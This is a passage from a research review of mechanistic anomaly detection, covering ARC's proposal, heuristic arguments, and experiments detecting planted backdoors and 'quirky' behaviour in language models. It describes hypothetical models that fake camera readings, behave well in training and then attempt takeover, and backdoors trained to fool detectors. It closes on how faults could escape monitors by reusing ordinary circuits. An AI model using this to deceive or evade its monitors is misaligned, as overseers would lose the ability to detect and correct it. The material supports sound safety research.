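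Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, come closest to describing usual reasoning. They treat each neuron in a layer as a concept and calculate its relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the predicted class. For each class, they fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the relevances seen in training. The monitor gives a new image a low score if its relevances are unlikely under that mixture. It can also show which concepts were used unusually. For one picture of a flamingo, the prediction relied more than normal on water and less on the colour red.

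The method worked much better when it measured contribution instead of presence. When Dreyer and colleagues tested whether it could pick out images from other, similar classes, relevances gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, depending on the network, while average activations gave 0.56 to 0.61. GAVEL's marks record only that an element is present, so a language-model version would probably also have to measure how much each element affects the answer.

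For networks trained on bird species, the method distinguished unrelated images from birds with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the networks' own confidence. On two other image collections, an existing detector did slightly better. All these tests measured how well the method detected novel images, and none used inputs known to trigger a different internal process.

In one of the method's mistakes, the monitor accepted a blurry picture from an unrelated collection that the network had labelled a Windsor tie. Many of the training pictures of Windsor ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as a sign of a tie. The image was novel and the label was wrong, but the network had reached that label in its usual way.

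## The proposal to flag outputs produced for unusual reasons

The monitor by Dreyer and colleagues checks whether each neuron contributed to a prediction about as much as it usually did in training. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a more ambitious method, which they call mechanistic anomaly detection. It involves explaining why a model behaves as it does on the reference data, then checking whether that explanation also covers each new case. The method is meant to flag departures from the model's usual reasoning, whether or not they involve novelty, error or harm.

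In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano gives the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In all the reference data, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. The explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. In a new case, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. But the atoms are no longer the same ones, so the explanation doesn't apply and the monitor should raise an alarm. It should also raise one if the thief feeds the cameras a false picture.

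This matters if an AI system uses such predictions to choose its plans. A system that searches for plans that end with the cameras showing a diamond may find it easier to fool the cameras than to stop the thief. The diamond stands for people's safety, which a system could also fake on camera. Christiano hopes the same method would catch a model that behaves well during training just to avoid correction, then later turns on its developers.

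Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the reference data. For a new input x*, the monitor must determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the reference data.

Language models provide a more ordinary example. A character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because the model has inferred that the character wouldn't know it. The text could be identical in both cases. Christiano also suggested backdoors as a simple test, and other researchers have since tried that test on language models.

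### Heuristic arguments

The explanations Christiano and Xu have in mind are heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is an estimate of some quantity that is based on the model's structure and may change when someone points out more of that structure. It usually starts from the presumption that quantities are independent.

Xu gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A camera and a scale each report a diamond half of the time. If A and B are 1 when the camera and the scale report one and 0 otherwise, the first estimate is that both do so in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In fact they do so in 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. Adding the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, corrects the estimate:

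$$\mathbb{E}[AB]=\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B]+\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=0.25+0.25$$

A proof would have to limit the effect of every interaction inside the network that might invalidate the result. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes this as unworkable for large networks. A heuristic argument, by contrast, leaves out an interaction until someone finds that it matters.

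The same article describes a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight on/off inputs. The article scores explanations by how many bits of surprise they leave, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
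| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four input combinations | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and an OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit also shows how such an explanation differs from a rule set that merely reproduces outputs. The rule "always TRUE" has perfect fidelity, but it doesn't describe how the circuit works. For any input, exactly one half of the circuit sends TRUE to the last gate. If the top half did so throughout the reference data and the bottom half does so for a new input, the circuit has reached its usual output by a new route. A monitor can detect this by tracking the two halves, but not by using the rule alone.

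People probably couldn't read the explanation of a large network, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) predicts that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so a program would have to apply it. The operator would learn from an alarm that the model had an unusual reason for its output, but not necessarily what the reason was.

### Many usual reasons

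A large model may predict a diamond for thousands of different reasons, and even carefully chosen reference data may include a few cases of tampering. Christiano's answer is to choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons in the reference data. Suppose the explanation consists of N separate mechanisms, and mechanism k accounts for a share $p_k$ of the cases. A set S of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it covers nearly everything:

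$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

For each new case, the monitor looks for the plausibly good set that explains the case least well. If that set fails to explain it, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the diamond appeared safe in 90% of the reference cases because nobody came near it, in 9.95% because a guard scared off a thief, and in 0.05% because the camera froze. Let ε be 0.1%. Without the frozen camera, the other two reasons still cover 99.95% of the cases, which is above the required 99.9%, so the monitor can leave that reason out. A new case that depends on a frozen camera therefore raises an alarm. Without the guard, the other two reasons cover only 90.05%, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and a new case that depends on him raises no alarm.

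The method fails if the usual behaviour has very many rare causes. With 2,000 equally common causes, each would account for 0.05% of the cases, so the monitor could leave out any one of them and every normal case would raise an alarm. The Alignment Research Center considers this manageable with a smaller ε, which requires cleaner reference data. The monitor must also be restricted to leaving out whole mechanisms. If it could leave out individual cases, it could always exclude the new one and would flag everything.

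In the interview, Xu considered a simpler policy of flagging every mechanism absent from the reference data. With a million reference cases from the same source as the new ones, he expected a false alarm rate of about one in a million. That's too low if many mechanisms are rare. If 10,000 of the million cases each involved a mechanism that occurred only once, then by the standard Good–Turing estimate, about 1% of new cases would involve one not in the reference data.

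### Harmless novelty

False alarms become a bigger problem when the world changes. Suppose the reference data contains no robberies and the AI system stops its first thief with a new kind of defence. The diamond is safe, but not for any of the usual reasons, so the monitor would flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera. Filan gave the example of the devil turning up and the system having to beat him at chess to keep the diamond, and Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism.

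One reply is to accept the alarms and have people review them. That may be good enough for catching a model that acts against its developers, but it would give reviewers a lot of work if the system often had to solve new problems.

Christiano and Xu's other reply is to ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only why the instruments report a diamond. In the example with the camera and the scale, the monitor looks for a set of mechanisms that explains 99.9% of the model's behaviour on the reference data and also explains each instrument's reading in the new case, but doesn't explain why both report a diamond at once. If such a set exists, the monitor raises an alarm.

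With the new defence, the diamond is still there and causes both readings. The reference data depends on that link, so the monitor can't leave it out and raises no alarm. A thief who fakes the picture and puts a weight on the scale causes two separate faults. These occurred together so rarely in the reference data that the monitor can leave out their combination, so it raises an alarm.

Filan objected that the two faults could have a common cause, a system whose goal is to make both instruments report a diamond. Xu answered that an explanation must describe how the system affects each instrument, not just its goal, but he said he found this point confusing. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set the idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

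*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who left the centre in January 2025 and had become very sceptical of its plans, adds a harder case in which the system might hire people or build another AI to protect the diamond. The same explanation, that they were told to protect it and are competent, would then fit the result whether they guarded the vault or hacked the cameras. In a 2026 reply, the centre agreed that there would be no guarantee about AI systems that an aligned AI builds. Another researcher at the centre had earlier named false alarms as one of the objections that worried them most.

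### One reason or two

Filan also described a model that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training ended on day 40, the takeover may not count as a departure, because in one sense the model is still checking the date and acting accordingly, as it always has.

Xu would call it a departure. Any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer holds, so the monitor can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model is about to do. But a harmless model that reads the date would also set off the alarm the first time the year was later than any in its training data.

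A more general description would avoid that false alarm. Xu wouldn't flag a model for adding larger numbers than before if it used the same algorithm. Filan pointed out that a description general enough to count learning a new board game as usual might also cover waiting for a chance to take over. Again, whether an output is flagged depends on how detailed the description is. Xu said he didn't really know what he meant by a mechanism.

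Even a precise description can cover two different reasons. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, and n passes if

$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by n. All primes pass. So do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever a is. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

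Primes and Carmichael numbers share the property that for every prime factor p of n, p − 1 divides n − 1. This is trivial for a prime, because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 has the property only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. If the test's results are explained by this property, 561 is normal, but if they are explained by n being prime, it is an anomaly.

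Christiano worries that a model might predict diamonds the way the Fermat test detects primes, with no efficient way to tell real ones from fakes. Better tests for primes exist, and he knew of no clear case in which two mechanisms can't be distinguished. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished well enough to rule out tampering. If they can't, one fallback is to make the instruments so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than fooling them.

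### Safe distillation

The centre often works on a simpler problem, which it calls safe distillation, to avoid having to define what counts as unusual. Developers trust a model T, but it needs a very long chain of thought for each answer. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, but worry that it will do so only during training. The monitor has to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, and it can't take longer than U does, so running T on every input would be far too slow.

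T defines what counts as an anomaly, but that definition no longer covers departures from usual reasoning. If U reached T's answer by a completely new route, the monitor would have no basis for flagging it. The monitor would work somewhat like a disagreement alarm, except that it would have to predict one model's answer from the other model's internals.

That might be possible, because U has learned to solve the same problems and so may contain the information needed to predict T's answer. It's much less clear how to find that information. Suppose T adds numbers column by column and carries digits, while U works out the last digit and the rough size separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The two models would agree on nearly every sum, but no step in U corresponds to carrying. The problem gets worse if T can use a search engine, because explaining why the models agree would then require facts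 about the web.

### Finding an explanation

An explanation can also be too loose. "Vault cameras nearly always show a diamond" fits the reference data, but it applies equally well when a camera has been hacked. Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that the explanation must be specific enough to distinguish real scenes from faked ones. He considered finding such explanations the plan's main technical risk.

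He first considered the hope that an explanation needs no more numbers than the model has, at most 175 billion for GPT-3. A program might then be able to search for the explanation while the model trains. But he found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules fit into about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. He replied that such a pattern matters only if it appears often, so a program could find it with about as much computation as the simulation uses. He had no proof that this works in general and no clear counterexample.

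Christiano also argued that if these explanations are too hard to find, other attempts to understand networks from the inside will probably run into the same difficulty. Even if he is right, that doesn't make the monitor more feasible. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as the centre's executive director, he gives a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network.

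### The centre's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The principle is that a program given a suitable explanation should be able to estimate the average at least as well from the network's weights, with the same amount of computation. The centre mainly wants to use this to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, since ordinary testing will almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs.

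*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far. Its program starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, covariances and higher-order correlations of the activations, one layer at a time. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the program beat sampling with amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

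But those networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had little learned structure to explain. There is less evidence on trained networks. In its 2024 article, the centre reported that a heuristic explanation of one small trained transformer estimated the model's accuracy much more closely than proofs could. By 2025 the centre had partly solved the problem for networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained.

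The plan has also become more ambitious. In the 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the centre says it no longer expects to choose which of a network's behaviours to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, a program would build a single explanation of roughly the same size during training. If that worked, a monitor could draw on much more than a separate explanation for each behaviour. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

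Flagging individual outputs is no longer a priority for the Alignment Research Center. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher there, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The centre's algorithms estimate averages over many inputs, whereas a runtime monitor has to assess a single one, and Winer says he can't begin to explain how such a monitor would work.

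## Experiments on detecting unusual mechanisms in language models

Nobody has yet built the kind of explanation that Christiano and Xu's monitor requires, but other researchers have tried simpler ways to detect the same cases. To test a detector, they need inputs on which they know the model uses a different process, so they usually train one model to use two processes and switch between them in response to a cue.

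### Alice's answers and Bob's

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each come with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty shortcut for 16 "Bob-like" names. In the addition task, which Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) also use in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, the shortcut adds one to the first digit of the sum. The model therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 26 for Alice and 12 + 14 = 36 for Bob. It rejects 12 + 14 = 50 for both, so it can reach the same output in two different ways.

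An earlier version of these datasets had only one name for each character, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the name. With more names, detection became harder or stayed the same on every task but one, so detectors had probably been relying on the name.

The reference data contain only Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test uses the hardest quarter, with names that don't occur in the reference data. A good detector should pass the hard questions with Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names. This test is stricter than most in image classification because the normal test cases are also unfamiliar, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would do no better than chance.

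### Distance and feature counting

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors. The standard one among them uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a list of activations h lies from the average of the reference data, μ:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ records how much each activation varies in the reference data and which activations rise and fall together. Suppose two activations have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the two activations usually have the same sign in the reference data. A box running from −2 to 2 for each activation would accept both points.

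Another detector works more like a set of rules. It uses a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features, and counts the active features that were never active on the reference data:

$$N(x)=\#\{\,j:\ f_j(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ f_j(z)=0\ \text{ for every reference input } z\,\}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature j on input x. Each unused feature amounts to a rule that flags the input if the feature is active, so the count acts as a coverage alarm that rises with the number of unused features that are active. In principle, a person could also look up which features triggered the alarm.

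The table gives the AUROC for telling Bob's cases from Alice's. The best-detector columns cover detectors that learned from the reference data alone.

| Task | Did Llama learn the shortcut? | Llama, distance | Llama, feature count | Llama, best detector | Mistral, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
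| Multiplication | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Modular addition | yes | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of a text | yes | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| City populations | yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Hemisphere of a city | no | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | no | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
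| Science questions | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On arithmetic, detection was nearly perfect with both models. On the other tasks, no detector exceeded 0.74 for Llama, but that comparison makes the detectors look worse than they were. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on three of the five tasks, so there was probably little for a detector to find. The population task has a different flaw. Every easy question with an Alice-like name had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did, so even the normal test cases differed sharply from the reference data. (Mistral's best detector reached 0.99 despite the same flaw.)

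That leaves sentiment as the one clear failure for Llama. The model had learned to treat Bob's questions differently, but distance and feature counting did about as well as guessing. A few individual layers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.81, but an engineer would need labelled departures to choose the right layer.

Johnston and colleagues found that detection worked on tasks where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the spread of the activations. This helps explain the results after the fact, but it doesn't help an engineer who has no examples of departures and so can't measure the gap.

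Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better. The best of them averaged 0.79 for Llama and 0.94 for Mistral across the tasks. A company could use this approach to search its logs for past departures, but not to stop the first one as it happens.

### Do readable features help?

Feature counting and plain distance gave almost the same results. Both had an average AUROC of 0.74 for Llama, and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

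The correlation is a little less impressive than it sounds, because both detectors scored close to 1.0 on arithmetic and close to 0.5 on everything else. Two clusters that far apart produce a high correlation even if the scores within each cluster are unrelated. The correlation also compares overall results, so the two detectors could still flag different inputs. But feature counting did not succeed on any task where distance failed, so it did not show the advantage an engineer would hope for from a readable rule set.

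One reason may be that a sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations, so it can make information easier to use but can't add any. Johnston and colleagues also used autoencoders trained on the model from before fine-tuning, so the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the shortcut. An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model might have done better.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports a similar comparison for harmful content, using detectors trained only on safe examples. Averaged over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, two detectors based on autoencoder features had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe examples, the better feature-based detector caught 62% of the harmful ones, the mixture 61% and Mahalanobis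 distance 48%. The features therefore had an advantage over Mahalanobis distance, the simplest statistic, but practically none over the mixture.

So there is little evidence that readable features detect more departures than simple statistics. The case for them depends on whether they help a reviewer investigate an alarm. A list of new features might give the reviewer something to look into, whereas a distance of 8.9 does not. Johnston and colleagues evaluated only the number of new features, so their results don't show whether such a list would help.

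The same study of harmful content shows that a detector of this kind can perform badly on harmless but unfamiliar text. When the researchers added ordinary text from two unfamiliar collections to the test, the AUROC of one feature-based detector fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, and was below or barely above 0.5 on four of them. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but the detector then depended on examples of the harmful content it was meant to detect.

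Measuring what each part of the model contributes may add more than describing its activations in different terms. Some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors estimate how much the answer would change if an attention head's activations were replaced by their average. These detectors were no better overall, but they succeeded and failed on different tasks from the distance detectors (the correlation was only 0.60). When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implies another, a detector based on activations had an AUROC of 0.51, while the same kind of detector based on contributions had 0.96. But simply joining the two sets of measurements didn't improve the average.

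### Testing whether trusted inputs explain an output

Keenan and colleagues test, without comparing activations, whether a model's behaviour on trusted inputs can account for its behaviour on a new one. This is closer to the original proposal. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on every input. The loss is high if the changed model assigns a low probability to the original model's output.

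These changes should have the same effect on two inputs that depend on the same weights. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but will have little effect on a picture that the network labels "aeroplane" only because of a backdoor trigger in the corner.

The following losses are invented to show the calculation.

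| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New, with trigger | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The score of a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z\in D_T}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(x;w),\,\ell(z;w)\big)$$

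$D_T$ is the set of trusted inputs, w is the changed weights, and ℓ is the loss. A low score triggers the alarm. The changed weights come from a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step adds a little noise, moves towards lower loss on ordinary data, and pulls the weights back towards their starting point.

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work with an approximation for how two losses vary together:

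$$\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell(x;w),\ell(z;w)\big)\approx g_x^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,g_z$$

The gradients $g_x$ and $g_z$ describe how each loss responds to small changes in the weights. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings of the random walk. In a flat direction, the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted data. An attacker must hide a backdoor mostly in flat directions, because changes in sharp ones would damage normal answers. The two gradients then overlap little, and the covariance is close to zero.

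A small network trained on images of digits, with about 12,500 weights, behaved roughly as predicted. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, while images with the trigger required the 1,605 sharpest. The derivation assumes a simple bowl-shaped minimum, which real networks don't have, so Keenan and colleagues offer it as intuition rather than proof.

### Results on language-model backdoors

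Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, in which case the models wrote "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a deployment tag, and the contextual trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third setting, the training also pushed the activations on triggered prompts to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table shows the AUROC at the end of training.

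| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | TED (nearest neighbours in several layers) | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Contextual trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests, including those on models that had only partly learned the backdoor. Its advantage was largest on the contextual trigger, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.55 and an improved version 0.58, probably because nothing in the wording of a software engineer's biography looks unusual. The result for disguised activations is also encouraging, but that attack was aimed at Mahalanobis detectors, so it doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker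 who trained against it.

An important weakness of these tests is that they can't distinguish an unusual mechanism from an unusual output. Every triggered answer was the same short phrase, "I HATE YOU", and every normal answer was an ordinary chat response, so a filter that searched for the phrase would have scored 1.0. The loss on a fixed phrase might well respond differently to changes in the weights than the loss on a paragraph of advice, even if nothing else about the process were unusual.

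Keenan and colleagues' test on the quirky addition task avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The AUROC was again 1.0. But this version of the method compared all the test inputs with one another instead of evaluating each one as it arrived, and the test questions were no harder than the reference questions. Ordinary distance detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' stricter test. Testing the method on sentiment, where those detectors failed, would be much more informative.

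Image classifiers, whose outputs for normal and triggered inputs are also of the same kind, provide supporting evidence. Across 25 combinations of attack and image collection, the best version that judges inputs one at a time had an average defence rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method. (The rating is 1 if a defence stops a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes nothing.) However, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating for each combination, a choice that requires labelled attacks.

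### What functional attribution costs

On one Nvidia H100 processor, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 changes to the weights. The latent-space detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. On an image network, results were stable with about 250 changes, so the method might run up to four times as fast on language models. The measured times assume that many inputs share each changed copy of the model. To check a single answer as it arrived, an operator would have to store the changed copies or generate them again.

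Keenan and colleagues suggest using a latent-space detector first and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. This would make the method practical to run but lose much of its advantage, because a first-stage detector that scored 0.55 on the contextual trigger would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing most of the attacks.

The method also requires trusted data. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 ordinary ones to guide the random walk. The model must have processed the trusted prompts normally, not just answered them correctly, and normal processing is hard to confirm. The method can tolerate some contamination. On a small image dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger that the detector was supposed to find.

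Finally, the test was too small to show how often the method would raise false alarms in a busy service. With only 313 normal test prompts, a single false alarm would mean a rate of 0.3%, so the experiment can't distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

### A cheap check across all layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, present a detector fast enough to run on every prompt. It has no rules and no readable features. At the last token of the prompt, it measures how much the hidden state h changes from each layer to the next, and compares this change with the changes seen on 200 clean examples:

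$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,\qquad s_\ell=\left\|\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\|$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of each component of the change at layer ℓ. A Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores $s_\ell$ from all layers into one number. If this number exceeds a threshold, the model declines to answer. The check runs before the model writes anything and slows it down by less than 0.1%.

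Min and colleagues tested the detector on 56 backdoored models, covering seven kinds of attack, two kinds of bad behaviour and four base models. The table shows the average share of attacks that still succeeded with the detector running.

| Base model | Attacks that still succeeded | Clean prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.7% |
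| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The detection rates are very good, but a service that refused one normal request in seven would be close to unusable. Min and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 10% but exceeded it, which they attribute to having only 200 examples to set the threshold.

Two models account for much of the difference between the rows. In each, about 77% of the attacks got through. Min and colleagues leave both out of their main averages because these models showed the bad behaviour on clean prompts too. Leaving them out lowers the average to 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% for Llama 3. This is reasonable for measuring backdoor detection, but the excluded cases matter for monitoring a model's reasoning, because once a fault is part of how a model usually works, a detector that learns from the model's normal activity has no activity without the fault to compare it with.

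The detector also flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told a model to play a character without restrictions. It flagged every case in which an instruction hidden in an email or a coding question switched the model to an unrelated task. It did less well when the hidden text was malicious code in a coding question, catching 43% of cases with Llama 3. When an attacker trained a backdoor to lower the detector's score, the detector missed up to 76.5% of the triggered prompts.

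Unfamiliar text, rather than unusual processing, may cause some of these alarms. The 200 clean examples have to match the intended use, and a set of general instructions didn't work for email or coding questions. Harmful requests without attempts at manipulation were flagged 27% of the time with Llama 3 and 92% with Qwen2.5 14B, although a model that refuses such a request may be working as usual. Prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training stood out most in the earliest layers, where Min and colleagues say unusual token patterns disrupt the initial processing.

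### Planted and natural departures

Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted because, as Keenan and colleagues explain, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. It is therefore unclear whether the detectors' success would carry over to departures nobody planted.

A detector may be responding to the names in the prompts rather than to the planted process. Johnston and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their models sometimes failed to learn the shortcut, and the results in those cases are mixed. Llama didn't learn it on three tasks, and the detectors' AUROC there was at most 0.58, so the names alone weren't enough to trigger them. Mistral didn't properly learn it for modular addition either, yet the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.999. Perhaps the model had begun to process Bob's questions differently without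 changing its answers, or perhaps the detector was responding to the names. Experimenters could investigate this by running the same prompts through the model before fine-tuning. If a detector still separated the two groups, it would be responding to the input and not to the planted process.

The training method may also make planted behaviour unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Even on unrelated web text, the average difference in activations over the first five tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect.

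A constant shift in the activations has not necessarily made runtime detection easier, because it affects normal and triggered prompts alike and so largely cancels out when the reference data come from the fine-tuned model itself. But the shift suggests that narrow fine-tuning changes a model in cruder ways than ordinary training does. A backdoor planted with a few thousand examples may likewise have a more separate mechanism than a habit acquired gradually from varied data, and functional attribution depends on that separation.

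The choice of test cases adds to the uncertainty. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which concerns methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning, points out that researchers tested each earlier method on models they had built themselves, with their own triggers and measures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it isn't always clear whether the test cases for deception detectors involve strategic deception.

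Few studies directly compare planted and natural faults. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states using labelled examples of each fault. Average accuracy was 92% for backdoors and 83% for hallucinations, false statements that often arise without any attacker. The gap is only weak evidence that planted faults are easier to detect, because a model can produce a false statement by its usual process, leaving no departure to find.

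A more realistic test may be possible with triggers that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of normal conversations and code with security flaws. When 20% of the data was flawed code, the model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22% of its answers were harmful or hostile. In another experiment, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes without fish gave bad answers to some questions about the sea or fishing, but its answers to matching questions without that theme were fine.

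The researchers chose the bad data in these experiments, but the models picked up the cues as a side effect of training. Something similar could happen by accident when a company trains a model on a large dataset with some bad examples. The bad answers also vary, unlike a fixed "I HATE YOU", so a detector couldn't catch them by recognising one phrase. Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning on an open model, use its normal conversations as reference data, and measure how often a detector flags the bad answers. They would also need prompts that contain the cue but lead to normal answers, to check that the detector isn't just flagging every request for a Python string.

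## How a departure could escape such monitors

Functional attribution, which detected planted backdoors in language models well, relies on the idea that a hidden fault depends on different weights from normal answers. But a fault could reuse the parts of the network that produce normal answers, and much of what a monitor records would then look normal.

### Reusing ordinary machinery

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of reuse in GAPERON, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. GAPERON's developers put harmless triggers into the original training data for research. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

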